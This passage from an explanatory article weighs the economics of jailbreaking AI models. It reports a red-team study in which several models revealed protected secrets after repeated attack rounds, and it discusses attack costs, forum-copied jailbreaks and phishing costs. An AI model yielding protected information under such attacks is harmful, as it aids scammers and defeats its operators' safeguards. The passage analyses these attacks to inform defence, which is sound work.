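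Deep and colleagues also attacked three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence, and the results show the delay on a small scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one answer. An attacker with time for only 100 rounds would have got much less from Claude.

The cost of an attack is a useful measure because most attackers have limited money, skill and patience. However, FAR.AI's dollar figures apply to someone using FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. The first person to find a jailbreak bears most of the cost, and anyone who later copies it from a forum pays almost nothing until the company fixes the weakness.

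How long a jailbreak stays useful therefore matters as much as the cost of finding it. Suppose a scammer spends $14,000 on a jailbreak. If the scammer uses it to produce a million messages before the company notices, the jailbreak adds 1.4 cents to the cost of each. If the company closes the account and repairs the weakness after 1,000 messages, the jailbreak adds $14 to each. The personalised phishing emails in BIFOLD's experiment cost about three cents each. Fast detection can make an expensive jailbreak unprofitable for a scammer even when the safeguard has failed.

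Many scammers and propagandists make only ordinary requests, so safeguards that resist jailbreaks don't raise their costs. They spend money on new accounts, web domains, advertisements and staff, and defenders can raise those costs only by finding and closing the accounts and sites they use.
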